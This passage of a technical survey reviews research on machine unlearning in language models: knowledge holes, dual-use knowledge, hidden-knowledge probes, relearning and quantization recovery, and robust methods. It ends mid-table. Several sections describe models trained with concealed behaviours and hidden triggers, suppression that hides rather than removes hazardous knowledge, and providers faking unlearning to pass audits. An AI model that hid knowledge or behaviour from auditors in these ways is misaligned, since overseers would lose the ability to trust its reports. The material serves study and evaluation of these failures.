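In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) looked for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. They took keywords from the forget set and had a language model write ordinary questions about them. For example, if a forgotten text described mixing two chemicals to make a weapon, a question might be about mixing ingredients in cooking. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 10. The researchers tested RMU on Zephyr 7B and the other methods on Mistral 7B.

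| Method | MMLU before | MMLU after | Keyword questions before | Keyword questions after | Answers with the lowest grade after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a limit on drift | 53.5% | 51.6% | 7.3 | 2.3 | 75.2% |
| Gradient ascent with mismatched answers | 53.5% | 51.2% | 7.3 | 3.5 | 38.5% |
| NPO with retain loss | 53.5% | 53.6% | 7.3 | 3.7 | 31.7% |
| RMU | 58.5% | 57.4% | 7.8 | 4.5 | 45.7% |

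MMLU scores barely changed, but between a third and three-quarters of the answers to keyword questions became useless. After RMU, the model could no longer explain coherently how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry. Part of the difference comes from the format, because choosing an option on MMLU is easier than writing a full answer.

The paper reports that after RMU, answers to 98.7% of one set of questions received the lowest grade. The researchers had trained another model to search for questions that would make the unlearned model fail, and kept the ones that worked best. The figure therefore shows that such questions exist and are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users would ask them. The keyword questions are a better guide to that, since the researchers wrote them without looking at the unlearned models' answers.

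Retraining on the damaged questions restored many of the answers but brought back some of the harmful content. The share of harmful answers on the forget set rose from zero to 10% with ordinary training, and to 90% with an objective that pulled the model towards its original answers. Ko and colleagues then added the damaged questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning. This kept harmful answers at zero, but a new search after each of three rounds found new gaps, because a larger retain set protects only the knowledge included in it. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar test to models that also process images, using harmless requests for answers in the same form as the forgotten ones, such as step-by-step instructions.

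### Editing and unlearning compared

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *KnowledgeSmith*, an ICLR paper, that editing tends to go wrong in the opposite direction. They arranged facts from biology, economics, history and physics in hierarchies, with broad concepts such as the DNA double helix at the top and details such as the year of its discovery at the bottom. They then changed facts at each level in 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, using AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning.

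Editing often changed related facts that should have stayed the same, while unlearning often failed to change related facts that it should have. In open-ended answers, changes spread too far in 35% of cases with editing and 15% with unlearning. Old knowledge remained in 20% of cases with editing and 35% with unlearning. Models contradicted themselves in 30% of cases after editing and 12% after unlearning. Step-by-step reasoning sometimes helped an edit carry over to related facts, but could also bring back knowledge the model was supposed to have lost.

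This comparison has limited relevance to removal. Luo and colleagues used unlearning to steer the model towards a new fact, so both methods were attempting replacement. Unlearning also often failed at that task. With ten training examples, Llama 3 8B answered only 16.7% of four-option questions correctly after unlearning and 25% after editing, which is no better than guessing. A method that barely changes the target fact will also change other facts less. The results therefore don't contradict the heavy damage that Ko and colleagues found. Ko's team trained each model until it stopped giving the harmful answers, except for RMU, where they used a published model that had already forgotten much of the material.

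### Dual-use knowledge

The trade-off is hardest when useful and harmful work depend on the same science. Vaccine design and pathogen enhancement both draw on virology, and people who repair software need to understand the same weaknesses as attackers. Removing every fact from which someone could deduce a dangerous procedure would also take away much of the ordinary science.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, tried to measure the overlap by recording the internal activity of Qwen2.5 14B on hazardous biology questions from WMDP and ordinary virology questions from MMLU, then plotting both in two dimensions. About 43% of the virology questions fell inside the region that held 90% of the hazardous ones. Reducing the vectors from 5,120 dimensions to two exaggerates the overlap, but the result still suggests that a simple boundary around "virology" would be in the wrong place.

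Some researchers try to remove harmful uses of a concept instead of the concept itself. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) built 2,583 pairs of examples, each containing a harmful and a harmless use of the same concept. The pairs cover 68 concepts, including cybersecurity and disinformation. They trained models on both halves and then tried to make them unlearn the harmful half. To measure success, they subtracted a harmfulness score from a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1.

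On Llama 3.1 8B, RMU was the best of the four unlearning methods, with a difference of 0.31. A model trained only on the harmless half scored 0.62, so a model can learn the useful side of at least these concepts without the harmful side. A model trained to refuse harmful requests scored 0.43, but this training leaves the knowledge in place. The benchmark leaves out catastrophic hazards such as bioterrorism. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful examples and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones, so differences in style may also have made the two halves easier to separate.

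Unlearning cannot enforce a boundary based on use if the same fact helps both a vaccine researcher and an attacker, because removing it hinders both. The developer can only control when the model gives the answer. Lee and colleagues do this by marking hazardous sentences with a special token during training. The model learns to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and to refuse them when it isn't, and the company running the model never supplies the token.

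On open-ended questions, the marked model refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions but also 30.1% of the ordinary virology ones. After RMU, the model almost never refused, and 91.2% of its answers to hazardous questions were wrong. But graders still found usable hazardous detail in 13.8% of its answers, compared with 6.9% for the marked model. Like an output filter, however, marking does not remove the knowledge from the weights.

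The method in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) is meant to locate the boundary between hazardous and harmless knowledge inside the model. It runs harmless questions that closely resemble hazardous ones, finds the main directions of the activity they produce, and prevents unlearning from changing the weights along those directions. It resembles AlphaEdit but protects the useful knowledge closest to the hazardous material instead of general text. In the late attention layers of four small models, the protected activity took up only 8% of the available dimensions on average, which seems to leave plenty of room for unlearning.

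One version reduced harmful responses from 22.5% to 3.9% on Qwen3.5-4B, but only from 30.6% to 23.3% on Gemma 3 4B. Both models still answered the matched harmless questions correctly. A version that needs no training lowered Gemma's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions by only two percentage points. Unused dimensions help little if the hazardous knowledge depends on the protected ones, which may have been the case in Gemma.

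To work, removal would therefore have to select individual facts that every dangerous route needs and that legitimate work rarely uses, such as the details that turn general virology into a working protocol. DUMIC's cut has roughly this form, but it would have to weight facts by how much vaccine researchers need them instead of by how confident the model is. Developers would also need experts to choose the facts, and test questions about the useful knowledge closest to them, where the damage is likely to be greatest. For some subjects there may be no such facts, because every step of the dangerous procedure also has an ordinary use. The developer then has to choose between losing useful science and leaving the hazard in the model.

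## Testing for hidden knowledge with questions and internal measurements

An unlearned model can fail a benchmark and still contain the answers. Developers and outside auditors can look for this hidden knowledge without further training, but what they can find depends on their access. Anyone can ask the model questions. Someone who can see its probabilities can check whether it still assigns a relatively high probability to an answer it doesn't give, and someone with the weights can examine the internal activity that produces the answer.

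### Harder questions

Gupta and colleagues tested four versions of Llama 3.2 3B, each of which had unlearned two invented TOFU authors by a different method. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote questions meant to draw out the forgotten facts, and it rewrote and retried any that failed. It used eight styles, including role-play, appeals to authority, multiple choice and sentence completion. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. With 40 questions in eight styles, each unlearned model was tested 320 times. The table gives leak rates in per cent.

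| Method | Forget quality | All tests | Direct questions | Multiple choice | Sentence completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 77.5 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 80.0 | 50.0 | 77.5 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 45.0 | 75.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 70.0 | 95.0 |

Without unlearning, the model leaked in 87.5% of tests, so even the best method prevented only about one leak in six. Direct questions exposed leaks about as well as most of the more elaborate question styles.

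A model can have both high forget quality and a high leak rate, because forget quality depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed set of answers. The leak rate depends on what the model writes and how many attempts the attacker gets.

The facts that leaked most after one method were mostly different from those that leaked most after another. Across the 320 tests, the correlation between any two methods' leak scores was at most 0.29. A developer who switches methods therefore has to repeat the whole test.

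The true rate of recovery may be well below these figures, partly because the 0.2 threshold counts replies that reveal only part of an answer. Gupta and colleagues also had a person check ten replies, and the automatic judge agreed with the person on seven. In two of the other three, the judge counted a plausible but wrong answer as a leak. In the third, the model revealed the fact, but the judge's score fell just short of the threshold. Ten replies are too few to estimate an error rate. The judge's scores correlated strongly (0.924) with word overlap between the reply and the correct answer, but a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one.

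Some of the apparent leaks may also be guesses. In one of the paper's examples, the model treated with SimNPO correctly stated that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an invented author, was born in Kuwait City. A model that had never read about him might well guess the same from his name. Running the same attacks on a model never trained on the two authors would show how many of the leaks are guesses, which the comparison with the original model can't do. The results also come from one small model and two fictional people, so the exact rates may not hold for larger models or real facts.

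The researchers also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them without adversarial rewording. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) leaked information. The rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish, and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. These results don't show that other languages are safe, because the test used plain questions and a different measure, word overlap. If that measure compared replies with English reference answers, it would have missed a correct answer in Arabic script. The model had also learned about the authors in English, so it might have struggled with some of the translated questions even before unlearning.

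Questions can show that a model has kept a fact, provided that the fact is hard to guess. They are much weaker evidence that the fact has gone. Suppose a developer makes 300 varied attempts to get a model to name Norvik's chief executive and all of them fail. The true success rate is then probably below 1%, but an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time and makes 1,000 independent attempts has a chance of getting the name at least once of

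$$1 - 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.99996$$

The attacker would still have to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which is easier when the answer is a chief executive's name than when it is a step in an unfamiliar laboratory procedure.

### What the probabilities reveal

A model may pick the wrong option in a multiple-choice test and still assign a higher probability to the text of the correct answer than to the alternatives. Anyone with access to these probabilities can check for this.

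Membership inference is an established use of probabilities that tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data, usually from how well the model predicts it. On a measure of this kind used by Gupta and colleagues, SimNPO came closest to the ideal score on all three of their TOFU tasks, yet it leaked in about three-quarters of the adversarial tests. A model can therefore stop showing signs that it was trained on a text and still be able to state what the text said.

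In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material and concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. They did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops Claude. A Chinese press account of the study, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives detailed figures.

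According to that account, the researchers tested 23 unlearned models on 1,987 questions. In the usual format, where a model picks A, B, C or D, some scored close to chance. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Fourteen of the models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

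Guessing would put the correct answer first only a quarter of the time, so a score above half is hard to explain by chance. But the score may partly reflect how well the correct answer's wording fits the question, rather than knowledge of cybersecurity, and unlearning would leave that cue in place. Testing a similar model that had never learned the material would show how much such cues contribute. Even so, the gap between the two formats makes a low multiple-choice score a poor basis for claiming that the knowledge was removed.

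The other nine models may still have the knowledge, because a method that disrupts a model's internal activity can also lower the ranking of the correct answer. Only internal measurements can distinguish this disruption from actual removal.

### Two ways of suppressing an answer

Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons, the units of the feed-forward blocks, before and after unlearning. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting single neurons because one neuron often responds to several unrelated inputs. In their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about the password-cracking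 tool John the Ripper and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases.

新智元 describes two ways in which the unlearned models suppressed their answers. The first resembles a backdoor, a trigger that changes a model's behaviour whenever it appears in the input. Here the trigger is text about cybersecurity, which sets off a disturbance that spreads through the model's later computation and spoils the answer. The trigger is an unintended side effect of training. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary multiple-choice test worked this way.

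A trigger of this kind would also explain some of the damage described in the previous section. If ordinary questions about computer security set it off, the model will fail those too, even if it still knows the answers.

In the second group, which includes gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it shortly before the output. Some neurons that are active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active as before, and up to several hundred times as active with TAR. Late suppression might be expected from gradient ascent and the NPO methods because their training penalises the probability of the answer. A change near the output can lower that probability without changing the earlier steps that produce the answer.

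A much simpler network shows how information can survive behind a silent output. Suppose a unit receives a signal $s$, which is 2 when a certain fact holds and 0 when it doesn't, and its output is

$$\max(0,\ s - t)$$

With a threshold $t$ of 1, the unit outputs 1 in one case and 0 in the other, so the next layer receives different inputs. If training raises $t$ to 3, the unit outputs 0 in both cases, although $s$ still differs between them. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reports an effect like this in a small artificial network, where restoring one saved threshold partly exposed the suppressed information. The same intervention could fail when training was also free to change the network's internal representation. The paper doesn't claim that unlearning in language models works the same way.

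Shone and Dunlap also intervened on the language models, so their evidence goes beyond matching patterns. Each model had about 460,000 neurons. According to 新智元, restoring a few dozen of them to their state before unlearning was enough, in several models, to put some of the suppressed answers back in first place. Because this requires the original model, and anyone who has that has no reason to attack the unlearned one, the intervention is useful as a diagnosis. If a few dozen neurons can block an answer, the rest of the network must still contain most of what the model needs to produce it.

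By comparison, making a model get a fact wrong usually takes more changes. In the companion study, 15 of 18 facts required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. After one such change, the model stopped naming Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* and named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. Disrupting a stored fact can therefore produce a wrong but plausible answer, so it is hard to tell from the answer alone whether the fact is lost or only hidden.

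### RMU's shallow and deeper effects

Researchers had already found signs of suppression in RMU in 2024. In an informal investigation over a few days, they compared Zephyr 7B with a version that had unlearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material. On hazardous questions, RMU mostly worked by adding a large meaningless component to the running vector from layer 8 onwards, and the model produced gibberish. On other questions, the model's activity hardly changed.

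When the researchers cancelled this component, the model became mostly coherent again and recovered about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on the biology questions and about 45% of what it had lost on cybersecurity. Much of RMU's effect was therefore shallow, but the remaining losses suggest that it also interfered with the knowledge more deeply. The researchers suspected that RMU had repurposed neurons the model once used to answer hazardous questions, but their preliminary tests were inconclusive.

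The later study found something similar in CUT, the early version of RMU, and in another method called K-FADE. In both, cybersecurity questions shifted the model's internal activity in a common direction. 新智元 reports that cancelling this shift raised the share of questions where the correct answer came first from 32–47% to 72–84%. The probability test alone would have made the removal look fairly convincing.

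Internal measurements can also reveal things a model has learned but doesn't normally show. In another of Shone and Dunlap's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 audited 58 models trained to have a concealed behaviour, such as belief in a planted falsehood or knowledge of a secret word they would never say. According to 新智元, it identified the behaviour correctly in 40% of audits when it could see only the models' outputs. This rose to 61% when it could also push a model along the main directions in which training had changed it, and to 75% when it could read the neurons as well. One model had learned to bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned that year, so the outputs contained no sign of the behaviour, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it in all three attempts. These models were trained to add behaviours, not to remove knowledge, so the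 percentages don't estimate how often an audit would catch failed unlearning.

### Measuring how much unlearning changed

With full access to the weights, a developer can also measure where unlearning had its effect. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, do this by estimating how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight. For a collection of texts $C$, the sensitivity of weight $i$ is

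$$\hat F_i(C; \theta) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{x \in C} \left( \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x; \theta)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}(x; \theta)$ is the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ when it predicts text $x$. The sensitivity is high if a small change to the weight would greatly affect how well the model predicts those texts. If $\theta'$ stands for the weights after unlearning, the overall shift is

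$$\Delta(C) = \frac{\lVert \hat F(C; \theta) - \hat F(C; \theta') \rVert}{\lVert \hat F(C; \theta) \rVert} \times 100\%$$

TRIAGE calculates this shift for the forget set, for related material that the model should keep, and for general text from Wikipedia, then assigns the result to one of four classes. If all three shifts are below 1.5%, the unlearning is a "no-op", meaning it did almost nothing. If general text shifted by more than 1%, and at least three-quarters as much as whichever of the other two sets shifted more, the unlearning is "globally destructive". The remaining cases are "partially localized" if the forget set shifted more than the related material, and "collateral dominant" if it didn't.

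Ataee and Triantafillou applied TRIAGE to 12 unlearning methods and four language models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used WMDP, TOFU and MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting news articles and books. The table gives some of the shifts, in per cent, for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP. Adaptive RMU sets the strength of RMU's push automatically.

| Method | Forget set | Related material | General text | Class |
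|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSV | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.23 | No-op |
| RMU | 7.05 | 6.04 | 0.24 | Partially localized |
| Adaptive RMU | 6.43 | 6.62 | 0.50 | Collateral dominant |

The labels make the two versions of RMU sound more different than they are. The margin of error for related material is more than one percentage point for both versions, so the measurements can't reliably establish which is more precise. Both changed the model's handling of related material about as much as its handling of the forget set, and left its handling of general text almost unchanged. This agrees with the benchmarks in which losses were heaviest close to the unlearned subject.

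TRIAGE also measures how the loss curves around the current weights, but the result was 22% to 29% even for the three methods in the no-op class. Much of that is probably noise in the estimate, and the classification doesn't use this measure.

A small shift is more informative than a large one. If RSV hardly changed how the model processes hazardous text, the model has probably kept the knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that a large shift shows only that something changed. RMU, for example, produces a large shift but leaves much of the knowledge recoverable. Small shifts are harder to interpret on TOFU, because a model may need only a slight change to lose a few facts learned briefly during fine-tuning. The class can depend on the model and the benchmark as well as the method, so a developer can't rely on a class obtained with a different model.

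### When the provider may be dishonest

These tests become less reliable when the company that did the unlearning also controls what the tester sees. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) showed with image classifiers that a provider can pass output-based checks without making the model forget anything. To fake forgetting a whole category, such as one person's face, they changed only the last layer, which turns the network's internal representation into a prediction. To fake forgetting particular images, they left the model unchanged, intercepted those images as they came in, and returned predictions typical of images from outside the training data. The checks wrongly indicated forgetting in 97.0% of cases for whole categories and 97.7% for individual images.

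A company with a chatbot could do the equivalent with an undisclosed filter. Suppose Dana Reyes asks a provider to remove her position from its model, and the provider only blocks questions about Norvik's management. The chatbot's answers would look like those of a model that had never learned who runs the company. Varied questions might expose a crude filter, just as a slightly altered image might have got past Zhou and colleagues' interception, which recognised only exact matches. Such questions would be less likely to expose a filter run by another language model.

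Output checks can also mislead when everybody is honest. Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, tested four unlearning methods on small networks that classify rows of tabular data, such as records of borrowers or patients. All four passed the usual checks on average. Membership inference did no better than chance, and accuracy on the retained data held up. Cosma and Finke then compared each unlearned network with one retrained from scratch without the forgotten records, using the vectors in the last layer before the output:

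$$M_2 = \underset{x \in D_f}{\text{mean}}\ \text{sim}(x) \;-\; \underset{x \in D_r}{\text{median}}\ \text{sim}(x)$$

Here $\text{sim}(x)$ is the cosine similarity between the two networks' vectors for record $x$, and $D_f$ and $D_r$ are the forget and retain sets. If unlearning has worked, the unlearned network should resemble the retrained one as closely on forgotten records as on retained ones, and $M_2$ should be zero. A negative value suggests that traces of the forgotten records remain. The researchers tested each method with three sizes of forget set and found significant traces in 10 of the 12 combinations.

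The traces were small, and the result depends on how one calculates the baseline. In a simpler version of the analysis, all 12 combinations were significant with the median, but only 3 were with the mean, and 5 changed sign. Cosma and Finke prefer the median because a minority of retained records match the retrained network poorly and pull the mean down. That is reasonable, but a regulator would want a measure whose results depended less on this choice.

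$M_2$ also requires a retrained model. A second measure, $M_4$, does not. It measures how closely each forgotten record resembles its nearest retained neighbour inside the unlearned network. If the resemblance is unusually strong compared with that among retained records, the network may still retain information about the forgotten record. An unusually weak resemblance suggests that unlearning may have pushed the record too far away, which also leaves a trace. Cosma and Finke also tried this measure on images, clinical text and face recognition. In the face-recognition models, it detected memorisation of individual people, and no unlearning method they tried brought the measure back to normal.

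Zhou and colleagues propose a check that is harder for a provider to cheat. An auditor runs the original and unlearned models on the forgotten data and on similar retained data, and records their internal activity. The check measures whether different units respond, how far each example's internal vector has moved, whether its nearest neighbours are still the same, and how well it still fits among examples of its type. The unlearned model passes only if the forgotten data changed more than the retained data on at least two of these measures, by more than randomly regrouping the examples would produce. In their tests, the check was correct in 98.9% of cases when the forgotten data was a whole category and 94.9% when it was individual images, and it rejected more than 99% of deceptive submissions.

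The main tests of this check used image classifiers, and those of $M_2$ used small classifiers for tabular data, so neither result shows how well the approach would work on a chatbot. Zhou and colleagues' check can catch a provider who has left the model itself unchanged, but not one who has only suppressed the knowledge. It looks for a change concentrated on the forgotten data, and RMU produces such a change in a language model, so an RMU-treated model would probably pass even though much of its hazardous knowledge is still recoverable.

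Internal measurement also relies on software that reports the model's activity accurately. A provider willing to fake answers could fake these readings too, or submit one model for inspection and serve another to the public. To rule that out, an auditor would have to run the weights on independent equipment and confirm that the public service uses the same weights.

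## Testing for hidden knowledge by further training

Researchers can question an unlearned model or measure its internals without changing it. In a relearning test, they instead train the model a little further and measure whether supposedly removed facts return. Training it on the same facts they test would prove little, because a model that had truly lost them could learn them again. In a good relearning test, researchers therefore train the model on some of the removed facts and ask it about others.

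Suppose a developer has unlearned the names of the chief executives of 200 companies, including Norvik. A tester retrains the model on 160 of the names and asks about the other 40, including Norvik's. The 160 names don't help the model work out the other 40. If it now names Dana Reyes, and does equally well on the other held-out companies, the names must still have been in its weights, and the retraining only reversed whatever had stopped the model from giving them.

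### The 2024 experiments

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by asking what would have happened if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning has completely removed this fact, the weights should not depend on whether the model originally learned 1948 or 1949, apart from random variation in training. With $Y$ as the answer, $\theta$ as the original weights and $U$ as the unlearning method, the condition is

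$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much the weights reveal about the answer. Deeb and Roger use accuracy on held-out facts as an approximate guide to this quantity.

The test needs facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, so it uses four datasets chosen for this. The first pairs 20th-century events with their years, such as the release of Pac-Man in 1980. The second consists of MMLU exam questions, grouped so that the questions used for retraining and the held-out questions come from different subjects. The third covers hazardous knowledge and keeps only 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, after strict filtering for overlap. The fourth gives invented people random years of birth, which the model first had to learn through fine-tuning.

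The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers. Deeb and Roger adjusted each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%. They unlearned all the facts in a dataset, retrained the model on four-fifths of them (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. Their recovery rate compares the result with the original model after the same retraining:

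$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every unlearning method. On the dataset of historical events, RMU left most of the knowledge recoverable even when it was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%.

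The birthdays were an exception. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35%. Facts from a brief round of fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from the original training, which is another reason not to rely on good TOFU scores. An earlier version of the paper reported recovery for the birthdays too, but its dataset accidentally listed some names more than once with different years. The result changed when Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates.

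Standard unlearning methods still fail this test two years after these experiments. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated it on Llama 3.1 8B. Gradient ascent and NPO lowered scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions to about the level of guessing, but retraining on other questions reversed almost all of the drop. Some newer methods, described below, do much better.

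### Why the test needs a control

The 88% figure gives a model credit for guessing. Suppose a model answers 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly, where guessing would score 25%. Unlearning lowers its accuracy to 30%. After retraining on other facts, it answers 73% of the held-out questions correctly. With chance subtracted, the recovered share of its knowledge is

$$\frac{73 - 25}{80 - 25} = \frac{48}{55} \approx 87\%$$

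Suppose a control model that never learned any of these facts goes through the same retraining and reaches 27%. Its recovered share is 2/55, or about 4%, so the retraining taught almost nothing about the held-out facts. Nearly all of the 87% must have come from knowledge still in the unlearned model.

If retraining left the original model at 80%, Deeb and Roger's ratio would be 91% for the unlearned model and 34% for the control. The control would therefore appear to have recovered a third of the knowledge, although it never had any. In their birthday experiment, a model that had never learned the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after retraining. A recovery rate just below 35% may therefore mean that the model had very little knowledge left to recover.

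Without a control, a tester can't tell how much the retraining itself contributed. If the control had reached 60%, hidden knowledge would be needed to explain only 13 of the 48 points. This could happen if the facts help to predict one another. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, found such an effect in knowledge-graph embeddings, which store a vector for each entity and relation and use these vectors to score fact triples. When they retrained such a model from scratch without the forgotten facts and then trained it further on other true facts, it partly inferred the missing ones. They therefore subtract the control's gain from the unlearned model's gain:

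$$\text{leakage} = (U_{\text{after}} - U_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Here $U$ is the unlearned model's score on the forgotten facts and $C$ is the control's. In the invented example, if the control started at 25%, the leakage would be 43 minus 2, or 41 percentage points. Two recent unlearning methods for knowledge graphs leaked on every graph and embedding type that Fazel and colleagues tested.

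General skills can also be mistaken for recovered knowledge. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, tested image classifiers that had unlearned a category. Several recognised it again after training only on artificial data. But only some of them recovered more than a network that had never seen the category, so the others may have been using general visual features.

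A control is easy to make for invented facts but rarely available for the WMDP benchmark. The same is true of the retrained models used as a standard for unlearning.

### Recovery without the forgotten facts

Further training can also restore knowledge unintentionally. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) used three unlearning methods to make Llama 2 7B forget ten TOFU authors, then tested whether further training brought back their full names. One training set contained other questions about the forgotten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors. With each method, the second set restored more of the forgotten names, even though only the first set contained them.

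Yoon and colleagues conclude that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared topic in restoring forgotten knowledge. Training on a sentence with the same structure as a forgotten one changes the weights in much the same direction as training on the forgotten sentence. In a test with Harry Potter trivia, even training on "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as training on passages about the novels.

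Earlier work attributed most of the recovery of unlearned facts to training on related topics, but its training sets differed in size, so the larger ones produced more weight updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement at the end could miss its peak. Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of training steps and recorded the highest recovery reached during training, and most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. They also found that rewriting the forget set in many different sentence structures before unlearning partly prevents recovery.

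*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers a possible explanation from a much simpler system. In a small network, unrelated training moved the weights almost directly back along the path that erasure had taken. If language models behave similarly, a company could bring back a withdrawn accusation by fine-tuning its chatbot for an unrelated purpose. Developers should therefore repeat their tests after every later round of training, even if nobody outside the company has access to the weights.

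Rounding a model's weights can restore unlearned knowledge without any further training. This rounding, called quantization, stores the weights at lower precision and is often used to run models on cheaper hardware. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that rounding to 4 bits tended to bring the knowledge back, while rounding to 8 bits had little effect.

The likely reason is that unlearning changes the weights very little, to protect other knowledge. Suppose it changes a weight from 0.312 to 0.318. The change survives rounding to the nearest hundredth, which gives 0.31 and 0.32, but not rounding to the nearest tenth, which gives 0.3 for both. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that if this happens to most weights, the rounded model is nearly identical to a rounded copy of the original. *QUAIL* (2026) reports that,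 at 4 bits, more than 99.9% of weights fell into the same rounding interval before and after standard unlearning, and that recovery exceeded 80% in some settings.

Recovery after rounding is particularly clear evidence of hidden knowledge because rounding adds no information about the forgotten facts. Rounding also seems easier to defend against than retraining. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery with its unlearning method at 4 or 8 bits, although 4-bit rounding somewhat reduced the model's general performance. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reduced recovery at 4 bits by looking for weights that still produce forgetting when changed slightly.

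The evidence from models that process images as well as text is more mixed. Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, made Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget the faces of three celebrities. After most unlearning methods, retraining on pictures of those people restored the model's ability to name them. With one method, retraining on 1% of the pictures undid more than 80% of the forgetting. Retraining on unrelated pictures did not restore this ability and made the model worse at recognising the people it was meant to remember.

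These results are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than Deeb and Roger's, because the retraining showed the model the forgotten people again, with their names. Recovery from so few pictures still suggests that some knowledge had remained, but confirming this would require a control model that had never seen those people.

### Methods built to survive retraining

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that most unlearning is reversible because it damages general concepts instead of just the target fact. A model can stop answering "Paris" to a question about the capital of France either by losing that fact or by losing its grasp of what "capital" means. In a small Llama model, the update that unlearned the fact about Paris also worked against "The capital of Spain is Madrid", 84% as strongly. Retraining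 on other capitals would repair the general concept and so bring back the fact about Paris.

They tested this explanation with 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same retraining. Forgetting usually survived retraining if it happened before the model's loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Retraining could reverse most of the forgetting that happened later. Deeb and Roger allowed a 5% drop in retain accuracy, which may be why they found so little lasting removal.

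CIR tries to leave the shared parts of the model alone. An ordinary update to a weight matrix combines the activity entering it with the gradient at its output. CIR first finds the directions that are most common in each across the forget set, then removes them. For an activity vector $a'$, from which it has already removed the average direction, this gives

$$a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a' \cdot p_i)\, p_i$$

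where $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are the most common remaining directions. CIR does the same to the gradient and computes the update from what is left. AlphaEdit also removes directions before changing the weights, but it does so to protect other facts, while CIR also aims to make the change harder to reverse. Sondej and Yang combine CIR with a loss that makes the outputs of feed-forward blocks on forgotten material unlike the original outputs.

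Xiao and colleagues tested CIR and two other techniques. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains the model so that small changes to its weights do not undo the forgetting. Their own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), concentrates the change in directions where the model's internal activity varies little. They argue that retraining quickly restores the directions with the most variation, because many texts share them. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B as percentages. The WMDP scores are the average probability of the correct option, and the MMLU scores come from the models that unlearned cybersecurity.

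| Method | MMLU | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, retrained | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – |
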